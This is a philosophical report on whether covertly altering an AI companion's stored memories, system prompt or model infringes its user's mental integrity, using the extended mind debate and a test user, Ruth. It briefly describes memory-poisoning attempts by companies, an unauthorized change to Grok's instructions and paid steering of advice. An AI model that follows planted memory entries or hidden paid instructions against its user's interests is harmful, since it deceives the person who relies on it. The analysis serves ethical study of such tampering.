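# Is Tampering with a Trusted AI Companion a Violation of Its User's Mental Integrity?

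## The question, the argument and six test cases

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that keeps a lasting memory of its user and that the user habitually consults and trusts as an assistant, adviser or friend. Replika and Character.AI are built for this purpose. Some people instead turn a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude into a companion by giving it a persona and memories. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes this practice in a study of twelve open-source systems and ten people who built or adapted their own.

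According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet turn to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions. Kim (2026), who covered the survey for the Korean outlet iNews24, adds that half of these users feel better after the exchange when they are stressed or angry. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Occasionally asking a chatbot a personal question is a looser tie than the definition above requires, so these figures do not measure how many people have a companion in the strict sense.

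Tampering with a companion means changing what it stores, says or does without its user's knowledge or consent. Some work in the philosophy of mind supports treating this as a wrong against the user's mind. If a companion can be part of its user's mind, then a person who secretly alters the companion has altered the user's mind, and may also have violated the user's right to mental integrity, which protects against certain non-consensual interferences with one's mind. Most people would describe the wrong less gravely, as hacking, fraud or sharp business practice that harms an account or a customer. This report asks whether the graver description is correct.

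### Inga, Otto and the notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that parts of the mind can lie outside the body. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turned through 90 degrees, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the button does some of their working-out. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Hardly anyone would deny that the implant's work is part of that player's thinking. The button does the same work but lies outside the skull, and excluding it for that reason alone would assume that the mind ends at the skull, which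 is the point in dispute.

Under the rule behind this reasoning, now called the parity principle, a process that would count as mental if done in the head also counts as mental when done outside it.

Clark and Chalmers used a different example to extend their argument from rotating a shape, which takes a second, to holding beliefs for years. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and walks there.

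Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, just as everyone has thousands of beliefs they are not thinking about at a given moment. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook. An opponent could reply that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. They answer that this adds "one step too many" to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, since he uses the notebook all day. Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by citing her beliefs about her own memory.

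They develop the argument with Twin Otto, who is a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. On their account, the two men have different beliefs about the museum even though their brains are identical. This step matters most for tampering, because if a difference in the notebook is enough to make a difference in belief, then anyone who changes the notebook changes the belief.

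The extended mind thesis is the general claim that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, and not only aids to it. Clark and Chalmers did not mean that anything a person glances at qualifies. They picked out four features of Otto's case, which later writers call the trust-and-glue conditions:

- The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
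- The information in it is directly available, without difficulty.
- Otto automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

As a resource loses these features, the word "belief" fits it less well. A diary that its owner often forgets to check is a less clear case of belief than Otto's notebook, and for almost everyone the internet as a whole probably doesn't qualify.

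Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief requires past endorsement, since people may pick up beliefs without endorsing them, either from images they never consciously notice or through tampering with their memory. Suppose a stranger writes a false address in Otto's notebook. Someone who requires past endorsement can say that the address never becomes Otto's belief, because he never approved it, while someone who drops the requirement has to allow that the stranger has given him a new belief. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto believes the new information in a notebook that someone has tampered with, but gave no categorical answer. They did deny that the mere possibility of tampering disqualifies the notebook, since a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain and she still has beliefs.

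### Causing a thought and being part of a mind

Coffee and street noise affect thinking without being part of it. On the embedded view, the rival to the extended mind thesis, the same is true of Otto's notebook. Outside things influence thinking, sometimes profoundly, but the mind stays within the organism. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe the dispute as one between causal and constitutive claims. Both sides agree that the notebook helps to cause what Otto thinks and does, but they disagree about whether it is also part of his mind, as his neurons are.

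The extended and embedded accounts can differ about when a wrong occurs. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd while Otto is asleep, so that he later goes to the wrong street. On the extended account, Otto's belief about the museum changes immediately, even though his brain is unaffected. On the embedded account, his mind doesn't change until he next reads the page and forms the false belief.

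Near the end of their article, Clark and Chalmers suggest that, on their view, interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases matter morally in the same way as interfering with the person. They gave the suggestion one sentence, and philosophers did not take it up in earnest until later.

### What a companion consists of

Otto's notebook is a simple object, and he wrote everything in it himself, while an AI companion has several parts, most of which someone else controls.

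One part of an AI companion is a language model, a program that generates replies using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Everyone who uses the product shares the same model, which usually contains no file on any one person.

Another is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software gives the model ahead of whatever the user types. It fixes such things as tone and role. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company, which makes Claude, opens every conversation in its apps with one and updates it from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, and some chats run on unpublished versions. Changing only these instructions can alter the replies. In May 2025 someone at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or someone with access to its systems, changed Grok's instructions on the social network X so that it would give a particular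 response on a political topic. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat.

An AI companion also depends on stored memories, without which it would be only a chatbot. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists several sources that the system can draw on, including past chats, the user's custom instructions, files, connected apps such as email, and saved memories, which are details that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT saved as useful. In the newer version of the feature, the software continually revises a broader summary of the user's situation. Users can read a summary, correct it and delete things from it. But the summary may omit details, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

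These memories do not always come from the user. Feng and colleagues found that the assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, whereas the companion app Miru also stores impressions that the model forms from the conversation, which the user may never have confirmed. Some systems also edit their records when nobody is talking to them. The assistant Sentient waits until the user is idle, then merges duplicate entries, resolves contradictions and sometimes updates its picture of the person. Another assistant, OpenClaw, has an optional background job that condenses recent material into a lasting memory file without notifying the user. Feng and colleagues read the code but did not run the systems, so these findings describe what the software would do, not what it was observed doing. Still, they mean that a companion's memory can change a good deal with no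 one interfering. A user who wanted to notice tampering would have to distinguish it from ordinary revision, and the conversation would give little help, since a familiar reply looks the same whatever record lies behind it.

Finally, the company chooses the model, writes the instructions, runs the memory and decides whether the service continues. People who build their own companions take over much of this, though most still depend on a company's model. Otto owned his notebook, but a companion is more like one borrowed from a stationer who can open it, rewrite its instructions and take it back.

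The company can therefore alter a companion's memories, instructions and model, or shut it down. Outsiders who gain access can do some of these things.

### The argument

The closest published model for the argument concerns computers and phones. *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (Carter and Palermos 2016) asks whether having one's computer compromised could be a personal assault, defined as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties. Carter and Palermos add that external devices can be part of those faculties if the person has integrated them in the right way, so intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly a personal assault. They argue that law and ethics have to catch up if minds extend into devices, but they do not try to prove that minds do. Their test for integration requires more than trust and easy access, because the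 person and the device must also affect each other continuously in a feedback loop. A list of phone numbers on a SIM card fails this test because the influence runs only one way.

With companions in place of gadgets and mental integrity in place of assault, the argument has three premises:

1. Some AI companions are parts of their users' minds.
2. Altering part of a person's mind without consent infringes that person's right to mental integrity.
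3. Tampering with such a companion alters part of its user's mind without consent.

Therefore tampering with such a companion infringes its user's right to mental integrity.

Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means doing so without sufficient justification. The conclusion is about infringement, so someone could accept it and still think that tampering is sometimes justified, for instance to prevent a suicide.

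The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. The extension premise, that some companions are parts of minds, combines two claims, that minds can extend beyond the body and that some actual companions meet the conditions for this. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a means of human enhancement, describes a man called Theodore who has a moral adviser on his phone wherever he goes and accepts its advice "without hesitation". By the extended mind thesis, one might say that when the adviser reasons about ethics, Theodore is reasoning. A critic could accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind but deny that Theodore's adviser is part of Theodore's, because the adviser reasons as well as remembers.

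The integrity premise, the claim about rights, has wide support in a weaker form than the one above. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, find a general consensus that the right protects people against non-consensual interference with the mind, "or certain forms thereof". That qualification could be a problem for the premise, because if the right covers only certain forms of interference, altering part of a mind without consent does not always infringe it. Tesink and colleagues also note that most defenders of the right seem to have assumed that the mind is in the brain, so their support may not carry over to notebooks and companions.

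The alteration premise, that tampering with the companion alters the mind, needs its own defence even if the other premises hold. A new cover on Otto's notebook alters the notebook but none of his beliefs. Some changes to a companion may be like that, so the argument needs a way to tell which ones alter the mind. Vold and Hernández-Orallo give a strict answer for what they call an "AI extender", an AI system that works as part of its user's own thinking. In a passage quoted by Clowes and colleagues, they hold that manufacturers may not update or discontinue such a system without informed consent, and that on a strict reading of the thesis, modifying it is comparable to modifying the brain. Few software companies could currently operate under that consent rule.

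One can also defend something like the conclusion without the extension premise. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) appeals to cognitive liberty, the freedom to control one's own mind without interference. It argues that systematically disrupting the environment in which a person reasons calls for proportionate justification, even if the AI system is only scaffolding and not part of the mind. If so, the conclusion may depend less than it seems to on whether the AI is part of the user's mind.

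### Ruth and the six cases

General claims about tampering are hard to check, so it helps to consider a single user and vary what happens to her companion.

Ruth is 62, keeps the books for two small firms and lives alone. She has used the same companion for three years. It is on her phone and answers at once. She consults it before almost any decision about money, health or family and acts on the answer without checking. She told it most of what it stores, and the software inferred some of it. Her own memory is good, unlike Otto's, but she has stopped using it for things she knows the companion has. Two years ago her brother Daniel finished repaying a £4,000 loan from her. Ruth told the companion that evening and has not thought about it since. Without her phone she could not say whether Daniel ever paid her back.

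In the planted-entry case, an outsider gets into Ruth's account and changes the record to show her loan to Daniel as unpaid. A week later Daniel asks for help with a deposit on a flat. Ruth asks the companion how things stand between her and Daniel, is told that he never repaid her, and turns him down. The case is realistic. Microsoft's security researchers have found companies trying to get entries that favour them into AI assistants' memories without the users noticing, as reported in Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

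In the unread entry case, the same outsider makes the same change at midnight, has second thoughts and restores the original at five in the morning. Ruth is asleep throughout, and the change never affects anything she reads, feels or does. If she relates to her companion as Twin Otto does to his notebook, and if a belief needs no past endorsement, she believed for five hours that Daniel owed her £4,000. On the embedded view, the change to the companion did not alter her mind.

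In the paid steering case, the company signs a deal with an insurer and changes the companion's standing instructions so that it favors the insurer when Ruth's options are close. The company doesn't tell her. Her stored memories are unchanged, and the policy she buys is a decent one. The case concerns payment that influences the companion's answers, not advertising in general. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes ads that are labeled, separate from the answer and have no influence on it.

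In the update case, the company replaces the model with a newer one. It posts a notice on its website, which Ruth does not read, and it does not ask her. Her memories carry over word for word, but the replies are brisker and the same entries now lead to different advice. The companion used to advise patience with Daniel and now suggests putting things in writing. ChatGPT users have been through a more public version of this. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had already removed the model once and brought it back when some paying subscribers said they needed more time and preferred its warmth and conversational style. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

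In the withdrawal case, the company closes the service. Ruth gets a month's notice and a file with the text of her entries, but nothing that will answer her questions. The record of Daniel's loan is somewhere in the file, among several thousand others. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists exposure to such closures, which the industry calls sunsetting, among the traits that make companions risky for the people attached to them. Nobody has deceived Ruth or put anything false into her records, and she knows what is happening, but she has not consented to it.

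In the silent correction case, a software fault has swapped two digits in one of Ruth's entries, so the year of her last tetanus jab reads 2021 instead of 2012. The company finds the fault, corrects her entry and those in every other affected account, and tells no one. When Ruth next asks whether she is due for a booster, she gets the right answer. Like the outsider in the planted entry case, the company has changed her memories without asking, which changes what she will say and do about something she has never thought to check.

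## Do AI companions meet the conditions for being part of a mind?

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, Ruth's companion may not hold any of hers. The trust-and-glue conditions suit a notebook, whose pages stay as they are and whose owner wrote every line. Ruth's companion contains some notes of that kind, such as the record of Daniel's loan, but it also contains entries that the software inferred, and it produces advice that did not exist until she asked for it. These differ so much that a single verdict on the whole companion would be misleading.

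### Constancy

Ruth consults her companion as regularly as Otto consults his notebook, but the companion is less dependably available because it runs on a company's computers and she needs a connection to reach them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a live language model connected to an online questionnaire failed to answer about 10% of requests, possibly because the system was overloaded. A commercial companion is presumably more reliable. Even a 10% failure rate would not clearly disqualify it from being part of Ruth's mind, since Inga keeps her beliefs even though she sleeps every night and sometimes can't recall a name.

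A resource also doesn't have to last forever to be part of a mind. In the withdrawal case, Ruth loses something she had relied on for three years, but that doesn't show it was never part of her mind, just as losing a belief through a stroke doesn't show that a person never held it.

Variation in the answers is a bigger difficulty. Otto's page reads the same every day, but a language model can give different replies to the same question. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) explains that the model writes a reply piece by piece. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and an algorithm picks one of the most likely. This hardly matters for a stored fact, because "he paid you back" and "that loan is settled" mean the same thing. But the substance of advice may vary. If Inga's memory gave her 53rd Street one day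 and 51st the next, most people would say that she had no settled belief about where the museum is. The same goes for Ruth if her companion recommends patience with Daniel on Monday and a written agreement on Tuesday.

The update case turns that kind of variation into a lasting change overnight, though only in the advice.

### Access, and a chatbot called Digital Andy

The information in Otto's notebook is directly available to him. Ruth can reach her companion in seconds, but she never opens its memory the way Otto opens his notebook. Software searches the memory for her, and a model puts the result into words.

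Many systems do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant text from a database and adds it to the user's question before the model replies. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a chatbot built this way, Digital Andy, which answers questions as if it were the paper's co-author Andy Clark. The team split 58 of Clark's publications, nearly 980,000 words in all, into passages and used another program to turn each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user types a question, the app turns it into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt, without changing the model itself.

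They tried cutting the texts into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. The chatbot could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the texts were cut into paragraphs, but with sections it failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. The sentence about Lolo was in the database both times, but one mention of a cat in a long section makes little difference to the numbers, so the search missed it.

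Ruth's record of the loan could likewise be intact but out of reach. This is no reason to exclude the companion, since Inga too may fail to recall a name when asked one way and recall it when asked another. But it does mean that the candidate for a part of Ruth's mind is the store together with the search. In the withdrawal case, she keeps the store but loses the search. She may still find the loan if she thinks to look for "Daniel", but that is much less like believing something than asking the companion and being told.

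Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy whether the *model* has an extended mind, with the database in the role of Otto's notebook. Two doubts came up, and both are relevant to Ruth.

One concern was that the database may have added little, because the model had already learned a good deal about Clark in training. When the team switched off the database and asked who Otto was, the model commented on the name's Germanic origins. When they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it answered correctly. They then imagined an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. In their view, the notebook still counts as part of her mind, just as someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in their head is still calculating on paper when they use paper. The notebook would stop counting only if Inga read it and then ignored it. This helps the extension premise,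 because Ruth, whose memory is sound, does not need Otto's illness to qualify.

The other doubt was about who starts the search. Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy's app runs the search and passes the results to a model that did not start it. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, though they disagreed about how much weight this point deserves. They thought newer designs, in which the model determines when to search, might avoid this problem.

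Ruth is better placed than the model because she asks the question and the answer changes what she does. Software does the searching for her, but Smart and colleagues considered a variant of Otto's story in which a man called George looks things up for him. They allowed that Otto's mind might still extend, provided George is responding to Otto's requests or anticipating his needs. Ruth's search software plays George's role. In the paid steering case, the software also follows an insurer's instructions, and it is much less clear that it still meets this condition.

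Digital Andy's prompt also included an instruction not to mention the retrieved passages, so the user can't tell which parts of a reply came from the database and which from the model's training. Otto, by contrast, recognises his own handwriting in his notebook. This blending is least troublesome for private facts such as Daniel's loan, which no model learned about in training, and most troublesome for general advice, where the model can add a lot from its training.

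### Do people accept the answers unchecked?

Otto uses his notebook without checking whether it is right. Experiments can test whether people treat AI the same way. In two sets published in 2026, researchers gave people an AI designed to give wrong answers. This makes the results easier to interpret, because relying on good advice is sensible and tells us little about whether people check it.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought. Most could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, and briefly explain each answer.

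In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, and those who had the chatbot used it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all three experiments. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with one got 71.0% right where it was accurate and 31.5% where it was not. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

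The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much judgment people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided, and participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the damage.

How carefully people check an AI's answers also depends on what they gain by checking. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each right answer and immediately told them whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. The people who said they trusted AI most were the most likely to accept its wrong answers.

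Marcoccia and colleagues studied something slightly different, people's willingness to admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any of them. Some people could consult a language model, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time and people with it 6%. In a repeat with answers prepared in advance, so that the tool could not fail, the figures were 44% and 3%.

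When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right and people without it got 27.5%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100 and people without it averaged 29.6. Gaining ten cents for a right answer and losing ten for a wrong one helped only a little. Even with reminders of the money before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, against 41% for people without it. Showing the AI's advice to people who had not asked for it also made little difference.

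These experiments don't quite test the endorsement condition. Otto trusts a notebook he has relied on for years, while the participants used an unfamiliar system for a few minutes and had little to lose. They were also asked about puzzles and film trivia rather than their own lives, where they would have had some memory to check the reply against. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people would give up answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. But if people accept most of the errors of a chatbot they have only just met, someone whose companion has given her good answers for three years may well accept more.

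The effect of money also matters because it suggests that endorsement can vary with the stakes. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's endorsement of his notebook seems settled, but real people may take an AI's word on a recipe and check it on a mortgage. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this with the extended mind, suggesting that the stakes help determine whether AI advice replaces a person's judgment or only informs it. A companion might then meet the endorsement condition for some of its user's questions but not others. Ruth's companion meets it even for money and health, which puts her at the trusting end of the range.

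### Past endorsement

The record of Daniel's loan meets the condition of past endorsement about as well as a line in Otto's notebook does, because Ruth supplied it herself. An entry the software inferred, such as that she is anxious about money, meets it only if she has seen the entry and agreed with it. Feng and colleagues found that some companions store such impressions without asking the user to confirm them. Newly composed advice can't meet the condition, because it didn't exist earlier for her to approve.

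Clark and Chalmers were unsure that the condition was needed. Dropping it would let the inferred entries qualify, but it would do much less to help the advice qualify. Inga's belief about the museum exists before she recalls it, whereas before Ruth asks how to deal with Daniel there is no answer yet, only a model, a set of instructions and some records from which one could come. Ruth is sure to accept what the companion tells her, but that doesn't mean she already believes it. A devoted reader of a newspaper columnist is also sure to accept next week's column, and nobody thinks he already believes it.

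If we keep the condition, the planted false entry is not yet Ruth's belief, just as the stranger's address was not Otto's. But the outsider also erased the record she had endorsed, so she has lost a true belief. By the same reasoning, the silent correction restored one of Ruth's beliefs, if she had supplied the date of her tetanus jab herself.

### Extenders, feedback and matters of degree

A notebook may be the wrong thing to compare with an AI companion. Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions, which include endorsing the stored information, for beliefs. In their Tetris example, a button that rotates the pieces does a step in the player's thinking, and the player doesn't have to endorse it. A companion that compares insurance policies for Ruth might do a step in her thinking in the same way.

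Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of an AI extender is closer to this. According to *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea, an extender gives its user a new mental ability. The extender and its user together form an autonomous system, but the extender isn't autonomous on its own, as a delivery robot is. The paper's example is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app running and doesn't question its directions as long as everything seems to be going well. She knows her way around the city with the app, but would have almost no ability to navigate without it.

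The driver's trust has a limit, since she would presumably object if the app directed her into a river. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that extenders do not require automatic endorsement. A companion could therefore be an extender for a user who monitors it to some extent.

The requirement that an extender not be autonomous is harder for a companion to meet. A companion that only answers questions is close to the driver's app. One that rewrites its memory while its user sleeps, or acts on its own initiative, fits less well, and at some point it starts to look like another party in the relationship, an objection that needs separate discussion. Telakivi and colleagues also hold that whether a tool is part of the *agent* depends partly on whether the person is in control and not manipulated. By that test, the secret deal with the insurer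 might itself put Ruth's companion outside her agency, and a company could then claim that it had tampered with something that was no longer part of her. That claim would not help it much, since cutting a working part out of someone is also a way of interfering with them.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo have a more basic worry about control. They think the trust-and-glue conditions assume a passive resource, one that can't generate anything itself. Smooth use of a pencil or notebook is a good sign of integration, because everything the tool does comes from the person using it. They contrast this with a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements as she swings. She may feel completely absorbed in the game while the racket anticipates her movements and intervenes on a scale she doesn't notice. So the ease with which Ruth uses her companion is weaker evidence of integration than the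 ease with which Otto uses his notebook.

They propose a category, "midtended" cognition, for cases in which an AI contributes in the middle of a person's creative act, as when software finishes someone's half-written sentence. Exchanging whole messages, as Ruth does, falls outside this category and belongs with ordinary conversation. They compare working with generative AI more to thinking with other people than to thinking with a notebook, though they do not treat working with AI and thinking with people as the same.

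Palermos's test of continuous two-way feedback, which the phone numbers on a SIM card failed, ranks the parts of the companion in the opposite order from Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The record of Daniel's loan also fails the test, because it only informs Ruth. Conversation does better, since her question shapes the reply and the reply shapes her next question. The loop becomes longer when the companion stores what she says and draws on it months later.

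A conversation probably does not count as continuous, though. The racket and the player adjust to each other within one swing, while Ruth and her companion take turns and may be silent for hours. If turn-taking were enough, a long correspondence between friends would also count as continuous.

Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree on several scales, which avoids the need to choose a threshold. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's list of these scales includes reliability, durability, trust, the flow of information between person and tool, and how specific the tool is to its user. It also includes transparency, meaning both that the tool drops out of the user's attention and that its information is easy to understand, and transformation, meaning how much using the tool changes the user's own abilities. Ruth's companion does well on nearly all of these. She has had it for three years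 and trusts it, information flows both ways, its replies are in plain English, another person's companion would be useless to her, and she has stopped remembering things she knows it has stored.

These scores apply almost as well to the advice as to the records, so Heersmink's approach is the most favorable to companions of those considered here. But the scales set no threshold at which a tool becomes part of a mind, and a right needs one because it must either apply or not. The scales also don't measure who else can change the tool. Two people who are equally attached to their companions would get the same scores even if one companion ran on its user's own computer and the other on a company's servers.

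### The careful user and the trusting user

Margondai and colleagues favour the idea of an extender because they see a conflict in the endorsement condition. It requires a person to accept a language model's replies automatically, but a sensible person should not do so, because language models often state wrong answers with confidence. They conclude that a language model someone uses well is "consulted, not extended".

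This creates a dilemma for the argument about tampering. If Ruth checks what her companion tells her, it fails the condition and is no more part of her mind than a reference book. She is also fairly safe, since her bank statements would expose the planted entry. If she checks nothing, the companion can be part of her mind, and a false entry will directly affect her decisions. The argument therefore protects only the people who are easiest to deceive. A company could even escape it by persuading users to double-check, because the companion would no longer be part of the mind of anyone who did.

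Being easy to deceive does not in itself count against the extension premise, since Inga has no second memory to check the first against and is just as exposed to a surgeon who tampers with her memory. Defenders of the premise should instead worry about the careful user, who seems to lose a protection because she is careful.

The best solution is that checking and trusting can happen at different times. According to the podcast episode *Ep. 14*, Clark's May 2025 article on generative AI in *Nature Communications* describes AI systems as becoming part of how people think. He calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which means taking care over what we let into our extended minds. Someone who follows this advice checks a thing before letting it in, and can then use it without questioning it every time. Otto already does this when he writes an address down carefully so that he doesn't need to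 check it when he reads it.

Ruth can treat her notes the same way. On the evening Daniel repaid her, she could check that the new entry was right and rely on it from then on. She would be neither gullible nor constantly on guard, and the entry would meet all four conditions. This works only while the entry stays as she left it. She would have to know that the software's routine tidying will not rewrite it, and an outsider who changes it removes her reason for not checking it again.

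This division of labour does not work for advice. Ruth may have checked a hundred recommendations and found them all good, which is a reason to expect the next one to be good, but she has not checked that one. Better models will not remove the difficulty, because the more often a companion is right, the more sensible it is to stop checking, and the less likely Ruth is to notice when an insurer begins to pay to influence its answers.

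The extension premise is therefore much stronger for the cases that alter Ruth's records than for paid steering and the update, which change the advice but not her records. An opponent could accept that the record of Daniel's loan is part of Ruth's mind and still say that the insurer had paid to influence her adviser without altering her mind.

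## Objections to the claim that minds extend at all

Even the modest claim that the record of Daniel's loan is part of Ruth's mind assumes that minds can have parts outside the body. Many philosophers deny this. If they are right, the first premise of the argument about tampering is false, however much Ruth trusts her companion. They developed most of their objections with notebooks and calculators in mind. Some of these objections are weaker and others stronger when applied to a device that can hold a conversation.

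### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and his allies of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it is coupled to the thinker, meaning that the two interact causally. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The paper opens with a parody of Clark's reasoning, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Similarly, a rock would not become part of someone's memory even if they carried it everywhere, used it often and trusted it completely.

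Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think that it sees a spiral, yet the cell is part of the system with which the monkey sees. So the fact that a notebook can't think doesn't show that it isn't part of a thinker. Clark agrees that most kinds of coupling are not enough. The trust-and-glue conditions describe a particular kind, in which stored information is ready to guide what a person does, as their ordinary beliefs are. The rock stores nothing that could guide a person in this way.

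The accusation still applies to any argument that Ruth's companion is part of her mind simply because she has used it daily for three years and become attached to it. Aizawa argues in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* that although philosophers widely accept that the simplest arguments of this kind are fallacious, supporters of extended cognition underestimate how common they still are.

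Adams and Aizawa look for a "mark of the cognitive", a feature of a process itself that separates thinking from everything else. They propose that thinking consists of certain causal processes involving non-derived content. A white flag has derived content because it means surrender only by convention, whereas a thought about a dog is about a dog without anyone's agreement. Otto's notebook fails this test because it contains only written words, whose content is derived.

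They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) objects that they also lack a theory of how non-derived content arises. Clark's best reply accepts their test but asks whether every part of a mind has to pass it. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages of text that they can recall and read later. These images contain conventional writing, yet hardly anyone would deny that they are part of the Martians' memory. If memory can hold conventional symbols as long as the whole system understands them, the English sentence that records Daniel's repayment can be part of Ruth's memory too.

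The evidence that Adams and Aizawa gave for a difference between brains and devices is out of date. They pointed out that the brain can process language, recognise faces and drive a car, while DVD players, mobile phones and other electronics cannot. Machines now do all three. Brains and language models may still work on different principles, but anyone who relies on this has to say which differences matter and why.

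The test of non-derived content doesn't clearly rule out an AI companion. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their meaning by convention, since people can't pick out a set of nerve cells and agree on what its firing will mean. Nobody fixed the meanings of a language model's internal states by agreement either, because training produced them. But an opponent could say that these states derive whatever meaning they have from human text.

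But Adams and Aizawa reject a similar argument from Clark about people who picture sets as overlapping circles. Nobody could do this without an earlier convention for drawing sets that way, but Adams and Aizawa hold that this historical dependence doesn't make the content of the mental picture derived. The same may be true of the model's contents. If so, their test would exclude the sentence about the loan but admit the software that reads it. That doesn't help the argument about tampering, because software with contents of its own starts to look like a second mind rather than part of Ruth's.

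### The cheaper explanation

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, grants that people lean on their surroundings far more than psychologists once supposed, but denies that this makes the surroundings part of the mind. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if this embedded view explains everything the extended view does, we should prefer it because it overturns less of what we already think.

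He supports this with experiments on memory. In one kind, people learn a list of married couples and then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new pairs more slowly than they learned the old ones because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook can read the new pairs from the second page without this interference. In another experiment, people had to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence linking the words did better than those who read a ready-made one, whereas writing a notebook entry yourself doesn't make it easier to read.

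Rupert concludes that memory in the head and records outside it are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough to cover both explains very little. Remembering information takes more than having access to it, since someone who lives in a library does not remember everything in its books.

Companions are no closer to human memory in this respect. If Ruth tells her companion that Daniel has remarried, the old entry need not make the new one harder to store. Companions may have retrieval problems, as Digital Andy did with Clark's cat, but these differ from the way people forget.

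These differences give psychologists a good reason to study the two separately, but they are a weaker reason to deny that Otto has a belief. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She would probably perform oddly on memory tests, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Similarly, a patient with an implant that stored word pairs perfectly would show no negative transfer, and nobody would conclude that the patient had stopped believing things.

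Rupert also appeals to ordinary language. It sounds wrong to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach", but Otto does see the entries that supposedly make up his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry with the film character the Terminator, who sees the information he recalls displayed in his visual field. They argue that it is still his memory.

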